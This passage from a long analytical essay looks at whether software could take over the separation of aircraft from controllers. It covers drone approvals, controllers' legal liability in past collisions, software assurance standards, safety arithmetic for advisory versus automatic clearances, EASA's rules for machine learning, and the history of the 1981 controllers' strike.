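The FAA itself raised this problem with GAO. After an advisory committee recommended a similar rule in 2022, the agency said that low-flying aircraft without the equipment, and police or military aircraft with their broadcasts switched off, might not be able to give way. The FAA's proposal tries to address this with a cheap portable transmitter that any aircraft could carry. Prototypes exist, but in tests their signal could weaken considerably depending on where and how the pilot mounted them in the cockpit.

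General aviation groups, which represent many private pilots, told the FAA in 2023 that every drone should be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, perhaps with cameras, microphones or ground radar. Some private pilots dislike broadcasting because it lets others track them. Most of the approved waivers rely on receiving broadcasts. Drone companies object that extra sensors add weight, which makes a collision more dangerous. Researchers also told GAO that microphones pick up wind and traffic noise. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on these parts of the proposal.

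### Why drones got automatic approval first

Automation may have gone further with drones because nobody had to give up existing work. This is largely true of UTM, because controllers don't separate drones from one another at low altitude. It is less true of LAANC, which replaced manual approvals by FAA staff. But those approvals were a recent and growing administrative task, far removed from the radar controller's main job, and air traffic facilities kept control of the altitude ceilings for automatic approval.

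Another explanation for automatic approval is that drones carry no passengers. This makes a collision between two drones much less serious, but it doesn't protect the people in an aeroplane that hits one. In August 2021 a Cessna struck a Canadian police drone hovering at 400 feet on the final approach to an airport near Toronto. The lack of passengers explains UTM's freedom better than LAANC's, because LAANC operates close to airports and relies on altitude to keep drones away from people.

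The third explanation is volume. The FAA expects the equivalent of 26.5 full-time staff to process about 43,000 manual requests in fiscal year 2026. At the same rate, processing LAANC's expected 839,000 requests by hand would take over 500 more people and cost about $90 million a year, compared with about $3 million to maintain LAANC. The cost would probably be lower, because the requests staff now handle are likely harder than average. Manual approval was therefore possible but expensive, and it would still have been too slow for someone who wanted to fly the same afternoon.

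All three made automation more attractive, but I think the form of the decision mattered at least as much. The FAA could check most requests against a fixed limit that was safe regardless of traffic, so once controllers had chosen the limit, they had far less reason to check each case. Nobody has found a similarly simple limit for two airliners climbing and descending through the same sector.

### Air taxis and cargo drones

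The FAA plans to apply what it has learned from drones to its pilot programme for air taxis and similar aircraft. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) calls drones "a vehicle for low-risk experimentation and innovation in the airspace". Part 108 would open much of the controlled airspace near airports to drones flying beyond their operators' sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A separate FAA programme will examine drone operations at airports and in controlled airspace, as Daleo (2026) reports in *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*.

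Air taxis lack most of the features that made drones easy to automate. They carry passengers, and flights to major airports have to pass through airspace that controllers already manage. Controllers could also handle the number of flights expected at first. AVweb's *FAA Forecasts 24,600 AAM Flights in First Year* reports a forecast that comes to about 67 departures a day for air taxis, airport shuttles, cargo feeders and medical flights combined, a tiny fraction of the traffic that controllers already handle.

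Cargo drones are a better candidate because they carry no passengers, but a large one could still destroy an airliner. The reserved block of airspace is the part of the model most likely to transfer. Controllers could set aside a corridor in advance, let software separate the aircraft inside it, and close it when they needed the space, much as they can with U-space. They would still have to deal with any aircraft that left the corridor, and its operator would need a reliable way to reach them.

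Opposition from controllers may have weakened. Autonomy Global's *FAA Leaders Tell XPONENTIAL 2026* reports a drone industry conference talk by an FAA official who became a controller in 1996. He said that controllers and managers would have flatly refused to integrate drones at that time, but that this resistance had gone. But he was speaking for the agency that runs the programme, and accepting drones as traffic is a much smaller step than letting software separate them from airliners.

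The technology for sharing that airspace is also unfinished. The FAA wants all aircraft to exchange their positions electronically, with the first systems working by about 2035. GAO found that the FAA had not set clear roles or technical milestones for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. GAO recommended that the FAA do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

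## Who is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart

LAANC can approve drone flights by itself partly because an air traffic facility has already decided what is safe in each cell of the map. For airliners, the rules leave that decision to the controller on duty, and courts have long treated a controller's mistake as grounds for legal liability. Automation may have stayed advisory because nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes.

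### What the rules ask of a controller

International law puts the first duty on countries. *Annex 11*, ICAO's standards for air traffic services, requires each country to arrange those services in its airspace, and it lists preventing collisions between aircraft as their first objective. A country may delegate the work to a neighbour. Germany thought it had done this with the airspace over Überlingen.

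ICAO's *Air Traffic Management (PANS-ATM)* sets out procedures for controllers. When a conflict alert goes off, the controller must assess the situation without delay and, if necessary, act to keep or restore separation. American controllers work under the FAA's order JO 7110.65, whose *Chapter 2. General Control* gives first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts. The chapter also gives automated procedures preference over manual ones when workload and equipment permit.

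What a controller must do with a computer's output depends on which computer it is.

| Output | What the US order requires | Room to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | Evaluate it without delay and take appropriate action | The controller decides what is appropriate |
| Conflict probe warning, en route | Evaluate it and act as early as practical, as other duties allow | The controller decides what is appropriate |
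| Trial plan showing no conflict with a pilot's request | Make every effort to grant the request | The controller may refuse if it would probably disrupt another sector |
| Conflict probe warning, oceanic | Assume that the calculation is accurate and resolve the conflict | Only in listed cases |
| Pilot's report of a TCAS resolution advisory | Give no contrary instruction | None |

Under FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar*, a controller who silences an en route conflict alert acknowledges it, and the keystroke "signifies that appropriate action has or will be taken". A controller who then does nothing will find it hard to argue later that they didn't notice the alert.

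The duty to warn pilots is looser. Controllers must issue a safety alert if they are "aware" that two aircraft are, in their judgement, unsafely close. A note reproduced in *Safety Alert* makes this a first priority once the controller "observes and recognizes" the danger. A flashing alert makes it easier for a claimant to argue that a careful controller would have recognised the danger, though it doesn't prove that the controller did. Better warnings can therefore increase the legal risk of missing a conflict. Controllers also have a duty to evaluate every alert, so false ones add to their work. IFATCA (2025) reports that nuisance alerts have led some air navigation service providers to switch off their safety systems completely.

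The oceanic rule is an exception to the usual advisory arrangement. FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014) requires controllers to use the probe's results to maintain separation. They may override the probe only in a few situations, such as when they are applying a separation standard it doesn't support or have already resolved the conflict. They may never use their other tools to overrule it on a standard it does support. A later edition, reproduced in *Section 1. ERAM*, keeps these rules.

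Most of the ocean is beyond radar range, so controllers there have little to check the computer against. The computer's conflict probe determines whether a conflict exists, but controllers still choose the remedy and issue the clearance. The FAA gave the probe this authority in the same order that gives controllers their duty to separate aircraft.

eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft and makes the pilot "directly responsible" for its operation. A controller can still share fault for an accident. After a pilot and his passenger died in a crash at Reno in 2016, a judge dismissed the family's claim because she thought the pilot's negligence was the only cause. An appeals court told her to reconsider whether the controller shared responsibility, according to ABC News' *US judge reopens $6.5 million lawsuit blaming Reno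 air traffic controllers*.

### The American rule on who pays

On 1 November 1949, a P-38 fighter being tested by a Bolivian military pilot struck an Eastern Air Lines DC-4 from above and behind as the airliner was about to land at Washington National. All 55 people on the airliner died. The executors of two passengers sued the US government, which employed the tower controllers. The trial judge found that the controllers had cleared both aircraft for the same runway at about the same time and had not warned either pilot about the other in time.

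The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable. The Act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", and the government argued that directing air traffic was one. The government also argued that no private person regulates air traffic, so there was no comparable private liability.

In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Union Trust Company* (1955), the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. Cities had been running control towers since the 1930s, and the court knew of no reason why a private company couldn't run one. On discretion, the court separated planning from operations. The government had used its discretion when it decided to run the tower, "but the tower personnel had no discretion to operate it negligently". The court compared a careless controller to a mail truck driver who runs a red light. The driver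 makes many decisions about how to drive, but they aren't policy decisions. vLex's *Section 10.52 Air Traffic Controller Liability* (2016) notes that the Supreme Court affirmed the government's liability later that year.

In the later case of United States v. Varig Airlines (1984), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled for the government. After a fatal fire aboard a Boeing 707, the airline and victims' families claimed that the government had been negligent in certifying the aircraft. The agency had checked manufacturers' work by sampling instead of inspecting everything. The Court held that this was a policy choice about how to use limited staff, and that the government could not be sued for it.

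American controllers don't normally pay damages themselves. Since 1988 a federal law has made the government the only defendant when its employees are negligent in the course of their work.

The U.S. government admitted liability in December 2025 for the collision near Reagan National. Associated Press' *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) reports that the government did so partly because the controller had broken the procedure for relying on visual separation, and partly because the Army pilots had failed to see and avoid the jet. In the same filing, quoted by Good Morning America, the government denied that any negligence by the tower controllers caused the accident. The two positions are compatible because a negligence claim has to prove both a breach of duty and that the breach caused the harm.

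The dispute over causes may still affect how the defendants share the blame. American Airlines has told the court that the families should mainly pursue the government (Chiem, 2026, *American Airlines, PSA Eye Exit In DCA Midair Collision Suits*). The trial is due in April 2027 (AVweb, *Judge Sets 2027 Trial in Fatal D.C. Midair Collision Case*).

### When courts punish individuals

People whom the civil rules protect can still be prosecuted in criminal courts. On 10 September 1976 a British Airways Trident and an Inex-Adria DC-9 collided near Zagreb, killing all 176 people aboard. Gradimir Tasić was controlling the upper sector alone while a colleague went to find a controller who was late for his shift. He noticed the conflict very late and told the DC-9's crew to stop climbing. His display showed the Trident at about 33,500 feet, but it was at 33,000 feet, where the DC-9 levelled off.

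A Yugoslav court sentenced Tasić to seven years in prison for negligence and acquitted the other controllers. He served a little over two years, after controllers campaigned for his release. The court blamed the controller who gave the last instruction, although understaffing and a wrong altitude on the screen had helped make it fatal.

Japanese courts also convicted two individuals after the near miss between two Japan Airlines flights in 2001. They were the trainee controller who confused the flights and her supervisor, and the Supreme Court upheld their suspended sentences in 2010. The defence argued that the Boeing 747's captain had caused the accident by descending when TCAS had correctly told him to climb. The court held that the controllers' mistaken instruction had led him to descend, so his decision didn't excuse them. The defence's argument might be stronger for incidents after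 ICAO's 2003 rule change.

The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision never stood trial, because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation service provider, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth person received a fine. The court put much of the blame on the managers for tolerating one controller working alone at night.

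In a civil case in 2006, a court in Konstanz ruled that Germany had to compensate Bashkirian Airlines, which had lost the Tupolev. The court held that air traffic control was a task of the German state under its constitution and that no valid treaty had transferred it to Switzerland, so Germany was liable for Skyguide's mistakes. Germany appealed, and the two sides settled before the higher court decided. Families also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the companies behind the TCAS equipment, alleging that it was defective. Spanish courts found the companies liable, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld that finding in 2015.

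Between them, these courts held managers, a state and two manufacturers responsible for the same collision, even though a human controller was on duty.

### One faulty resolution, three designs

Suppose software at an en route centre resolves a conflict by having a Boeing descend to 33,000 feet. A programming fault has given the software the wrong altitude for an Airbus already flying at that level, and the two collide. The legal outcome depends partly on what the controller could do about the clearance.

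| | Controller | Provider and state | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The controller accepted it | Negligent if a careful controller would have seen the error | Pay for the controller's negligence | Liable if the software was defective, but can blame the acceptance too |
| (b) The controller could have stopped it | Negligent only with a realistic chance to notice and react | Pay for any negligence; may also face a claim over the design of the job | Liable if the software was defective; can blame the failure to stop it, less convincingly |
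| (c) The controller never saw it | Probably not negligent | Face claims over how they chose, installed and maintained the software | The most obvious target |

In case (a), much depends on whether the radar screen showed the Airbus's true altitude. If it did, accepting the descent resembles clearing two aircraft for the same runway, and the Union Trust rule applies almost directly. If the screen got the altitude from the same faulty program, the controller had nothing to check the clearance against. The controller's position would then be close to Tasić's, and a different court could easily be more lenient.

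Case (b) is harder because the controller's fault would be a failure to act. A controller who had 30 seconds and a quiet sector might well be negligent, but one who had five seconds while talking to another aircraft probably wouldn't be. The provider might then be at fault for giving its staff a veto they couldn't use. According to the ATM Master Plan, European providers already have to teach controllers when to trust a conflict alert and when it works less well, and a veto would require at least as much training.

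In case (c), the American rules could leave a gap. The FAA's decisions about whether to deploy the software and how thoroughly to test it first would look much more like the certification choices in Varig than like an error in the tower, so the government might be immune from the claim. It could still be liable if a technician had installed the wrong version or ignored a required update, because those are operational failures.

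The families would then sue the manufacturer. But in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability if they build to reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and disclose the dangers they know about. Lower courts disagree about whether this protection covers civilian equipment. If it does, victims could have a weaker claim when a fully automatic clearance causes an accident than when a careless controller does.

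Outside the United States the provider is often a separate company, and the state may be liable for its actions, as in the Konstanz case. Claims against software makers should become easier in the European Union. A directive adopted in 2024 expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

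Prosecutors could charge the controller in case (a), but in case (c) they would have to look for managers or engineers, as they did at Skyguide. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the risk in case (b), which is that a person with little real control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. To guard against this, IFATCA, the controllers' federation, has a policy that controllers should not be liable for a loss of separation caused by an automated system's resolution advisory, or for using inaccurate data that they had no way to check. Courts don't have to follow this policy.

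### Whether liability explains the advisory role

Fear of lawsuits probably isn't what stopped the FAA from automating. The Supreme Court settled the government's liability for controllers in 1955, and the FAA still proposed automatic clearances in 1981. If anything, the Varig decision gave the agency more legal protection for deciding to automate than for its controllers' daily work. The government also pays claims from public funds, so one collision can't bankrupt the service.

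Comparing countries also suggests that personal liability is not the main obstacle to automation. American controllers are protected from personal damages claims and prosecutors rarely charge them, while Yugoslavia, Japan and Switzerland have all prosecuted air traffic staff. Yet the United States has not moved well ahead of other countries in giving software authority over airliners. The countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

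Regulators can also change controllers' duties. The American order, like ICAO's procedures, suspends the controller's duty to separate an aircraft that is following a TCAS advisory. The oceanic rule requires controllers to rely on a computer's calculation. If that calculation were wrong, a controller who relied on it would still have followed the order, and a court would have trouble calling that negligent.

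The liability argument is stronger when applied to individual controllers. A controller who must answer for a clearance has good reason to refuse one they can't check, because an investigation can end their career even if their employer pays the damages. This helps explain why controllers ignore or reject advice, but not why regulators haven't taken the decision away from them. A controller's exposure is lowest in case (c), so one who cared only about liability would choose either to work out every clearance personally or to have no part in it. The worst arrangement for that controller is one where the software decides and a person has a few seconds to object.

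The later AERA plan had a similar weakness, because it left controllers responsible for clearances that the computer sent. The FAA could have fixed this by changing its order, as it later did for TCAS, but it would first have needed enough evidence that the software could be trusted to keep aircraft apart.

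## Proving that automated separation is safe enough

A regulator would want evidence that software was safe enough before letting it separate airliners by itself. Tests can't cover every traffic situation, so most of the evidence concerns how the developers designed, wrote and checked the program. The FAA (2018) explains in its guidance for buying new systems that "software does not fail in a probabilistic or quantifiable fashion". Engineers can estimate how often a power supply will wear out, but a programming fault is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

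A backup computer doesn't help much if it runs the same program. In August 2023, one flight plan containing two waypoints with the same name stopped the software that processes flight plans for NATS, the UK air traffic control provider. The backup received the same flight plan and stopped too.

### Six assurance levels

The usual standard for ground systems is RTCA's *Software Integrity Assurance Considerations for Communication, Navigation, Surveillance and Air Traffic Management* (2011), better known as DO-278A. RTCA is an American non-profit that writes aviation standards. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent standard as ED-109A. DO-278A has six assurance levels, which the FAA matches to the harm a failure could cause.

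| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Equivalent level for aircraft software |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Catastrophic | A |
| AL2 | Hazardous | B |
| AL3 | Major | C |
| AL4 | None assigned | None |
| AL5 | Minor | D |
| AL6 | Minimal, or no effect on safety | E |

AL4 is for software whose failure can't affect systems on board an aircraft. If a corrupted message from the ground could endanger the aircraft, the FAA wants at least AL3, so software that sends clearances by data link could hardly qualify for AL4.

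The October 2022 edition of the FAA guidance assigns a level in five steps:

1. List the system's functions.
2. Work out the worst credible effect on aircraft if each function fails. Extra work for controllers doesn't count.
3. Give each function the level that matches its most severe hazard.
4. Lower the level if the design justifies it, for example because an independent component would contain the failure.
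5. Assign levels to the individual pieces of software and hardware.

At every assurance level that affects safety, developers have to show that the program meets its requirements. *Software assurance level requirements for safety assessment of changes* (2017), a proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the main evidence. Developers trace each requirement up to the safety need behind it and down to the test that shows the program meets it. They also have to show that the program contains no functions that harm safety. Higher levels add tasks and require someone other than the original developer to check more of them. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C and 71 at level A.

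The higher levels also require more thorough testing. Suppose a program reports a conflict if two aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Under DO-178C, level C testing has to run every line, and here one test with both distances below the limits would do that. Level B testing also has to make each decision come out both ways, so the tester might add a pair 8 miles apart at the same altitude. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the altitude check. Level A testing has to show that each condition can change the result by itself, so the tester must also try a pair 3 miles apart horizontally and 2,000 feet apart vertically. The faulty program would report a conflict for that pair, revealing the mistake.

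Aircraft manufacturers have met requirements like these for decades. The *White paper on automation* (2014), by Airbus and the controller and pilot organisations ATCEUC, ECA and IFATCA, attributes cockpit automation partly to software with an adequate assurance level and partly to data of known quality. The standard therefore makes it difficult to give automation authority but doesn't rule it out. On the ground, data quality may be harder to fix than the software, because of the spoken clearances that never reach the computer.

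### Who approves ground systems

In the United States, the FAA approves its own air traffic control systems. The office buying a system reviews the developer's evidence. A safety director in the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control, then approves the overall safety assessment before the system goes into service. A separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, reviews some of the documents and must approve certain ones.

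The FAA also holds new software to a stricter standard than old software. It accepted everything in use before 14 March 2005 as a baseline, and the parts that later changes don't affect never have to meet DO-278A. An automated replacement would therefore need evidence that may never have existed for the software it replaced.

European providers must prepare a safety argument for every change to their software, and an outside regulator, usually a national authority, decides whether to review it. The *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) added rules for the equipment itself. It has three kinds of approval (EUR-Lex), and its recitals explain which equipment needs the strictest (Lexaris).

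| Equipment | Approval |
|---|---|
| Supports air traffic control, or communication between controllers and pilots | EASA certifies it |
| Other communication, navigation and surveillance equipment | An approved design or production organisation declares that it complies |
| Less critical equipment, such as weather systems | The provider or an approved organisation issues a statement of compliance |

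Manufacturers in the first two groups need EASA approval as organisations by September 2028. EASA can't certify a system until it has approved the company that makes it.

The FAA needs no outside permission to automate, yet it has not moved ahead of Europe. This is only weak evidence that an independent regulator isn't the main obstacle, since an agency that would have to answer for its own approval may be just as cautious.

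### One algorithm in two roles

The level of assurance a program needs depends on what else could keep its mistakes from causing an accident. For an advisory program, safety assessors count the controller as one such barrier.

*SESAR Solution PJ10-02a*, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2019 safety assessment of tools that help European controllers detect and resolve conflicts, classifies each hazard by the last barrier it gets through. Each class has a tolerable rate per flight hour, which the assessors divide by the number of hazards in the class and by a factor for how many aircraft are exposed.

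For bad advice to the controller in charge of a sector, the class limit is one event in 10,000 flight hours. The assessors allowed for 25 hazards and used an exposure factor of 2:

10⁻⁴ ÷ (25 × 2) = 2 × 10⁻⁶

This is one event in 500,000 flight hours. In this class, the controller has failed to resolve the conflict in the normal way, but a conflict alert and a last-minute instruction can still prevent a collision.

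Suppose that once in every 100,000 flight hours, a resolution algorithm levels off a climbing aircraft at an altitude another aircraft is using. If controllers reject 95 percent of these bad suggestions, a bad clearance reaches a pilot only once in 2 million flight hours, and the advisory version easily meets the target.

If the same algorithm sends its own clearances, all its mistakes reach pilots, five times as many as the target allows. The target may also have to be stricter. A conflict alert is useful only if the controller can work out what to do in a minute or two, and this controller hasn't been following the aircraft. If the assessors decide they can't rely on the controller, TCAS is the only safeguard left. The limit for hazards in that class is one event in 100,000 flight hours, shared between 10 hazards, so each is allowed one in 2 million with the same exposure factor.

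| | Advice | Sends clearances, conflict alert counts | Sends clearances, only TCAS counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad clearances allowed | 1 in 500,000 hours | 1 in 500,000 hours | 1 in 2 million hours |
| Mistakes the controller stops first | 95% | None | None |
| Mistakes the algorithm may make | 1 in 25,000 hours | 1 in 500,000 hours | 1 in 2 million hours |

The version with authority may therefore have to be up to 80 times as reliable as the advisory version, even though both run the same code. It would probably also need a higher assurance level, although SESAR's classes don't translate directly into DO-278A levels. A panel might rate the worst credible effect of bad advice as major, which means AL3, and that of a bad automatic clearance as hazardous or catastrophic, which mean AL2 and AL1 respectively.

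The advisory version's lower level is justified only if controllers catch enough of the mistakes, which in this example means rejecting at least 80 percent of the bad suggestions. If they reject only half, because traffic has grown or because they have come to trust the tool, the system misses its target by a factor of two and a half even though the software hasn't changed. SESAR's assessors assumed that controllers would notice a false conflict and correct for it, but Metzger and Parasuraman found that controllers can become worse at spotting what an automated aid misses.

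Time is often the simplest limit on a controller's ability to check the software. If checking a suggestion takes 15 seconds and the software makes ten suggestions in two minutes, a controller would need two and a half minutes to check them all, even without talking to pilots. A veto that expires after a few seconds is an even weaker safeguard, and controllers can't catch an error that also appears on their own screen. In such cases, assessors should give the controller little or no credit for catching errors and hold the "advisory" software to nearly the same standard as software with authority.

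The safety credit given for having a controller involved also gives agencies a reason to keep tools advisory, because a tool would be easier to approve with a person pressing the key even if that person no longer made the system safer.

EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht (MUAC), which controls high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, wants to use a system called ARGOS both to control traffic and to advise controllers. According to SESAR Deployment Manager's *AirSpace World 2023* (2023), ARGOS will issue clearances itself in basic traffic and help the controller in complex traffic. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* notes that the centre's existing tools only detect conflicts. MUAC's slides, *ARGOS*, describe an extra safeguard. After sending an altitude by data link, the system would compare it with the altitude the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits back. This would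 catch a pilot's mistake in selecting the altitude, but not an error in the clearance itself.

ARGOS would need its strongest safety evidence for the easiest traffic, because that is where it would act alone. This makes some sense because a controller who had to take over in simple traffic would have fewer aircraft to sort out.

### Three hundred million hours

An agency might prefer to skip the arguments about barriers and simply run the system until its record proves it safe. Suppose the regulator wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the software causes less than one accident in 100 million flight hours. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of 10⁻⁸ or worse, the trial has to be long enough that such a rate would produce a clean record no more than 5 percent of the time:

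e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05

λT ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3.0

T ≥ 3.0 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours

A single accident during the trial would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours, even if it was bad luck.

GAO puts United States traffic at more than 80,000 flights a day, or about 29 million a year. At an average of two hours each, which is probably generous, they add up to about 58 million flight hours. The trial of 300 million hours would therefore take about five years if the software separated every flight in the country, which nobody would allow before the trial had succeeded. At one en route centre with a twentieth of the traffic, it would take about a century. SESAR's limit for mid-air collisions, one in a billion flight hours, is ten times stricter and would take 3 billion hours to demonstrate. The count should also restart after any software update that could affect separation.

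Assessors can shorten the trial to a practical length by measuring bad clearances, which are more common than accidents. To show that the algorithm issues fewer than one bad clearance in 500,000 flight hours, they need 1.5 million hours without one, or roughly six months at that centre. The stricter limit of one in 2 million takes 6 million hours, or about two years.

To infer a low rate of collisions from a low rate of bad clearances, assessors also have to know how often the remaining barriers work and whether they tend to fail at the same time. TCAS is independent of the ground computers, but only about half of crews follow its instructions properly. The calculation also depends on future traffic resembling traffic in the trial, and a fault that only a rare combination of routes can trigger may not appear in two years.

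### Why machine learning fits the standard badly

Machine learning makes this statistical problem matter more because it weakens the evidence about how developers built the software. In conventional software, a developer can point to the lines that keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart, but a neural network may have millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to that requirement. A network's program also mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few tests could run every line of code and reveal almost nothing about which clearances the network would choose.

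In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) gives similar reasons. A learned system's performance depends heavily on its training data, and developers may be unable to capture its behaviour fully in requirements. It may also react badly when its surroundings change. For example, a model trained on one summer's traffic could perform worse after the provider redesigned its routes, even if its code stayed the same.

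EASA therefore wants additional evidence. Developers would define the conditions in which the system may operate and show that the training data represent them. They would also test how well the system performs on unfamiliar and disturbed inputs, and monitor its performance for decline once it was in use. Representative data would be especially hard to get for separation, because recordings of real traffic contain few dangerous conflicts. Simulators can supply more, but then the evidence depends on how realistic the simulator is.

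EASA divides AI systems into four levels. Level 0 systems only gather and analyse information, and level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems can make decisions and act under human oversight, while level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The agency warns that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and wants regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal situations too. The same question should be asked about the 95 percent in the example above.

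The rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU's AI Act, and it expects them to maintain the current level of safety. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance on level 3 systems and on reinforcement learning, the method Project Bluebird is exploring, with comments due by 12 August. The guidance covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. European regulators are therefore working out how to approve AI with authority.

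One way around the problem would be to have a learned system propose resolutions and a small conventional program check them. The checker could apply the standard NATS teaches its trainees and reject any clearance that wouldn't keep the aircraft apart without further instructions. Developers could build the checker to the highest assurance level and perhaps prove mathematically that it met its requirements, since DO-278A has a supplement on such proofs. The checker would do some of the controller's job as a safety barrier, and it wouldn't get tired or overloaded. But it would depend on the wind forecast and on a correct record of what pilots had agreed to do, so the proof would cover only part of the risk.

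### Amalberti's argument

Even good evidence about the finished system leaves the risk of changing over to it. René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, argued in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that very safe systems are hard to improve, and that trying to perfect them can make them more dangerous. He had in mind systems with about one disaster in ten million events, such as airline flying. His argument has four main premises:

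- Single breakdowns and errors no longer cause most accidents. Several small problems combine, each of them harmless alone.
- Incident reports are therefore poor predictors of the next accident, and the benefit of a safety measure takes years to show.
- Organisations keep adding rules and protections but rarely remove any, so the system becomes rigid and hard to understand.
- People stay in control partly by making small errors and correcting them. Preventing every error takes away that practice.

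The Überlingen collision fits the first premise well, because a resting colleague, a broken telephone line and a missing visual alert would each have been survivable alone. The collision near Reagan National is evidence against the second premise. The NTSB found records of more than 15,000 occasions in about three years when an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other near the airport. The records indicated the danger, but the FAA didn't act on them in time.

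Conflict alerts give the third premise some support, because they lose value when they go off constantly. But automatic separation would replace part of the existing system and might make it simpler, so it isn't quite the kind of measure Amalberti was criticising. His fourth premise is a stronger objection to automatic separation, because controllers would get less practice at solving conflicts.

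### What happens during a changeover

Past changes to air traffic control systems confirm that such changes can be dangerous. At Überlingen, the technicians' work on the sector layout had removed some of the controller's protections. In December 2014, a failure at NATS's Swanwick centre disrupted flights across southern England. The independent inquiry traced it to a software fault dating from the 1990s. The program used the wrong limit for the number of workstations, and nobody noticed until NATS added more the day before the failure. The FAA warns in its guidance that apparently insignificant changes can cause defects in unrelated functions.

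A change can introduce new risks and still be worth making. Adding TCAS to an already safe system made the conflicting instructions at Überlingen possible, but ICAO responded with a clearer rule and kept TCAS.

One of the two main ways agencies reduce the danger is shadow running, in which the new system receives live data but nobody who could act on its output sees it. This is a good test of a conflict probe, because engineers can compare its predictions with what happened. It is a weaker test of software that issues clearances. If the software would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turned it right, the traffic recorded after that doesn't show what would have followed a left turn, so engineers have to simulate it, including how pilots would have responded.

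The other way is to introduce a system in stages, with the FAA reviewing the safety of each stage separately. The FAA began using ERAM, the replacement for the en route centres' old computers, at Salt Lake City and Seattle and kept the old system available. ERAM sometimes attached flight data to the wrong aircraft, and controllers had to go back to the old computers. The FAA had hoped to finish at all 20 centres by the end of 2010 but took until 2015.

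Staging didn't reveal every fault in ERAM. In April 2014 a U-2 spy plane's unusual flight plan overloaded the system at the Los Angeles centre, and the FAA had to stop departures for about an hour. ERAM only supported controllers, who could hold traffic on the ground while it recovered. A similar failure would have been much more serious in a system that was itself separating aircraft in the air.

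An automatic separation system would also be harder to introduce in stages than ERAM was. The early stages would probably use quiet airspace, where success would be weak evidence that the system is safe in busy airspace. Controllers would have to switch between supervising the automation on some flights and separating others themselves, and this mix might be riskier than fully manual or fully automatic control.

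### The risk of standing still

Keeping the present system has its own risk, because people continue to die in accidents that a better system would have prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that the present system leads to one fatal collision every 20 years and that automation would halve the rate. Each year of delay adds an average of 0.025 collisions. If the changeover carries a one in ten chance of causing a collision, the new system would offset that risk in four years.

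| Collisions under the present system | Reduction from automation | Time to make up for the changeover |
|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 50% | 4 years |
| One in 20 years | 10% | 20 years |
| One in 200 years | 50% | 40 years |

The last row is close to Amalberti's point. The safer a system already is, the less there is to gain from replacing it, while the danger of the changeover may stay the same. The agency might replace the new system before its safety gains had offset the risk of introducing it. His argument is therefore strongest against a large, risky change to a system that works well, and much weaker against small changes that are easy to reverse. It doesn't justify the long delay in adding urgency levels to the conflict alert.

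The calculation also assumes that the present system would stay as safe as it is now. It could become less safe if traffic grew, equipment aged or facilities ran short of controllers, which would strengthen the case for change even if the software didn't improve. Nobody can measure the numbers in the table precisely, and agencies probably don't weigh the two sides equally, because investigators can trace a collision to a new computer but rarely blame one on the FAA's decision not to buy it.

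## Controllers' unions and new equipment

On 3 August 1981, just over four months after the FAA set out its plan for automatic clearances, most of its controllers went on strike. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), wanted higher pay, a shorter working week and earlier retirement. US law forbids federal employees to strike. President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return to work, then dismissed more than 11,000 who did not.

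The FAA kept traffic moving with supervisors, military controllers and the people who had stayed at work, and limited flights at busy airports. Rebuilding the workforce took years, partly because the government barred the dismissed controllers from their old jobs until 1993. The FAA hired many of the replacements within a few years of each other, so many became eligible to retire at about the same time, in the 2000s.

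The strike gave controllers a reason to distrust AERA, which the FAA had expected to at least double their productivity. Domogala still describes AERA's final phase as a way to "simply replace those pesky and disruptive controllers with automation". The plan predated the strike, so this description is poor evidence of what the FAA intended, but it suggests how some controllers remember the plan.

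PATCO lost its right to represent controllers in October 1981. The new workforce came to share many of the old complaints about workload and management, and in 1987 it voted for a new union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA).

### What the union can bargain over

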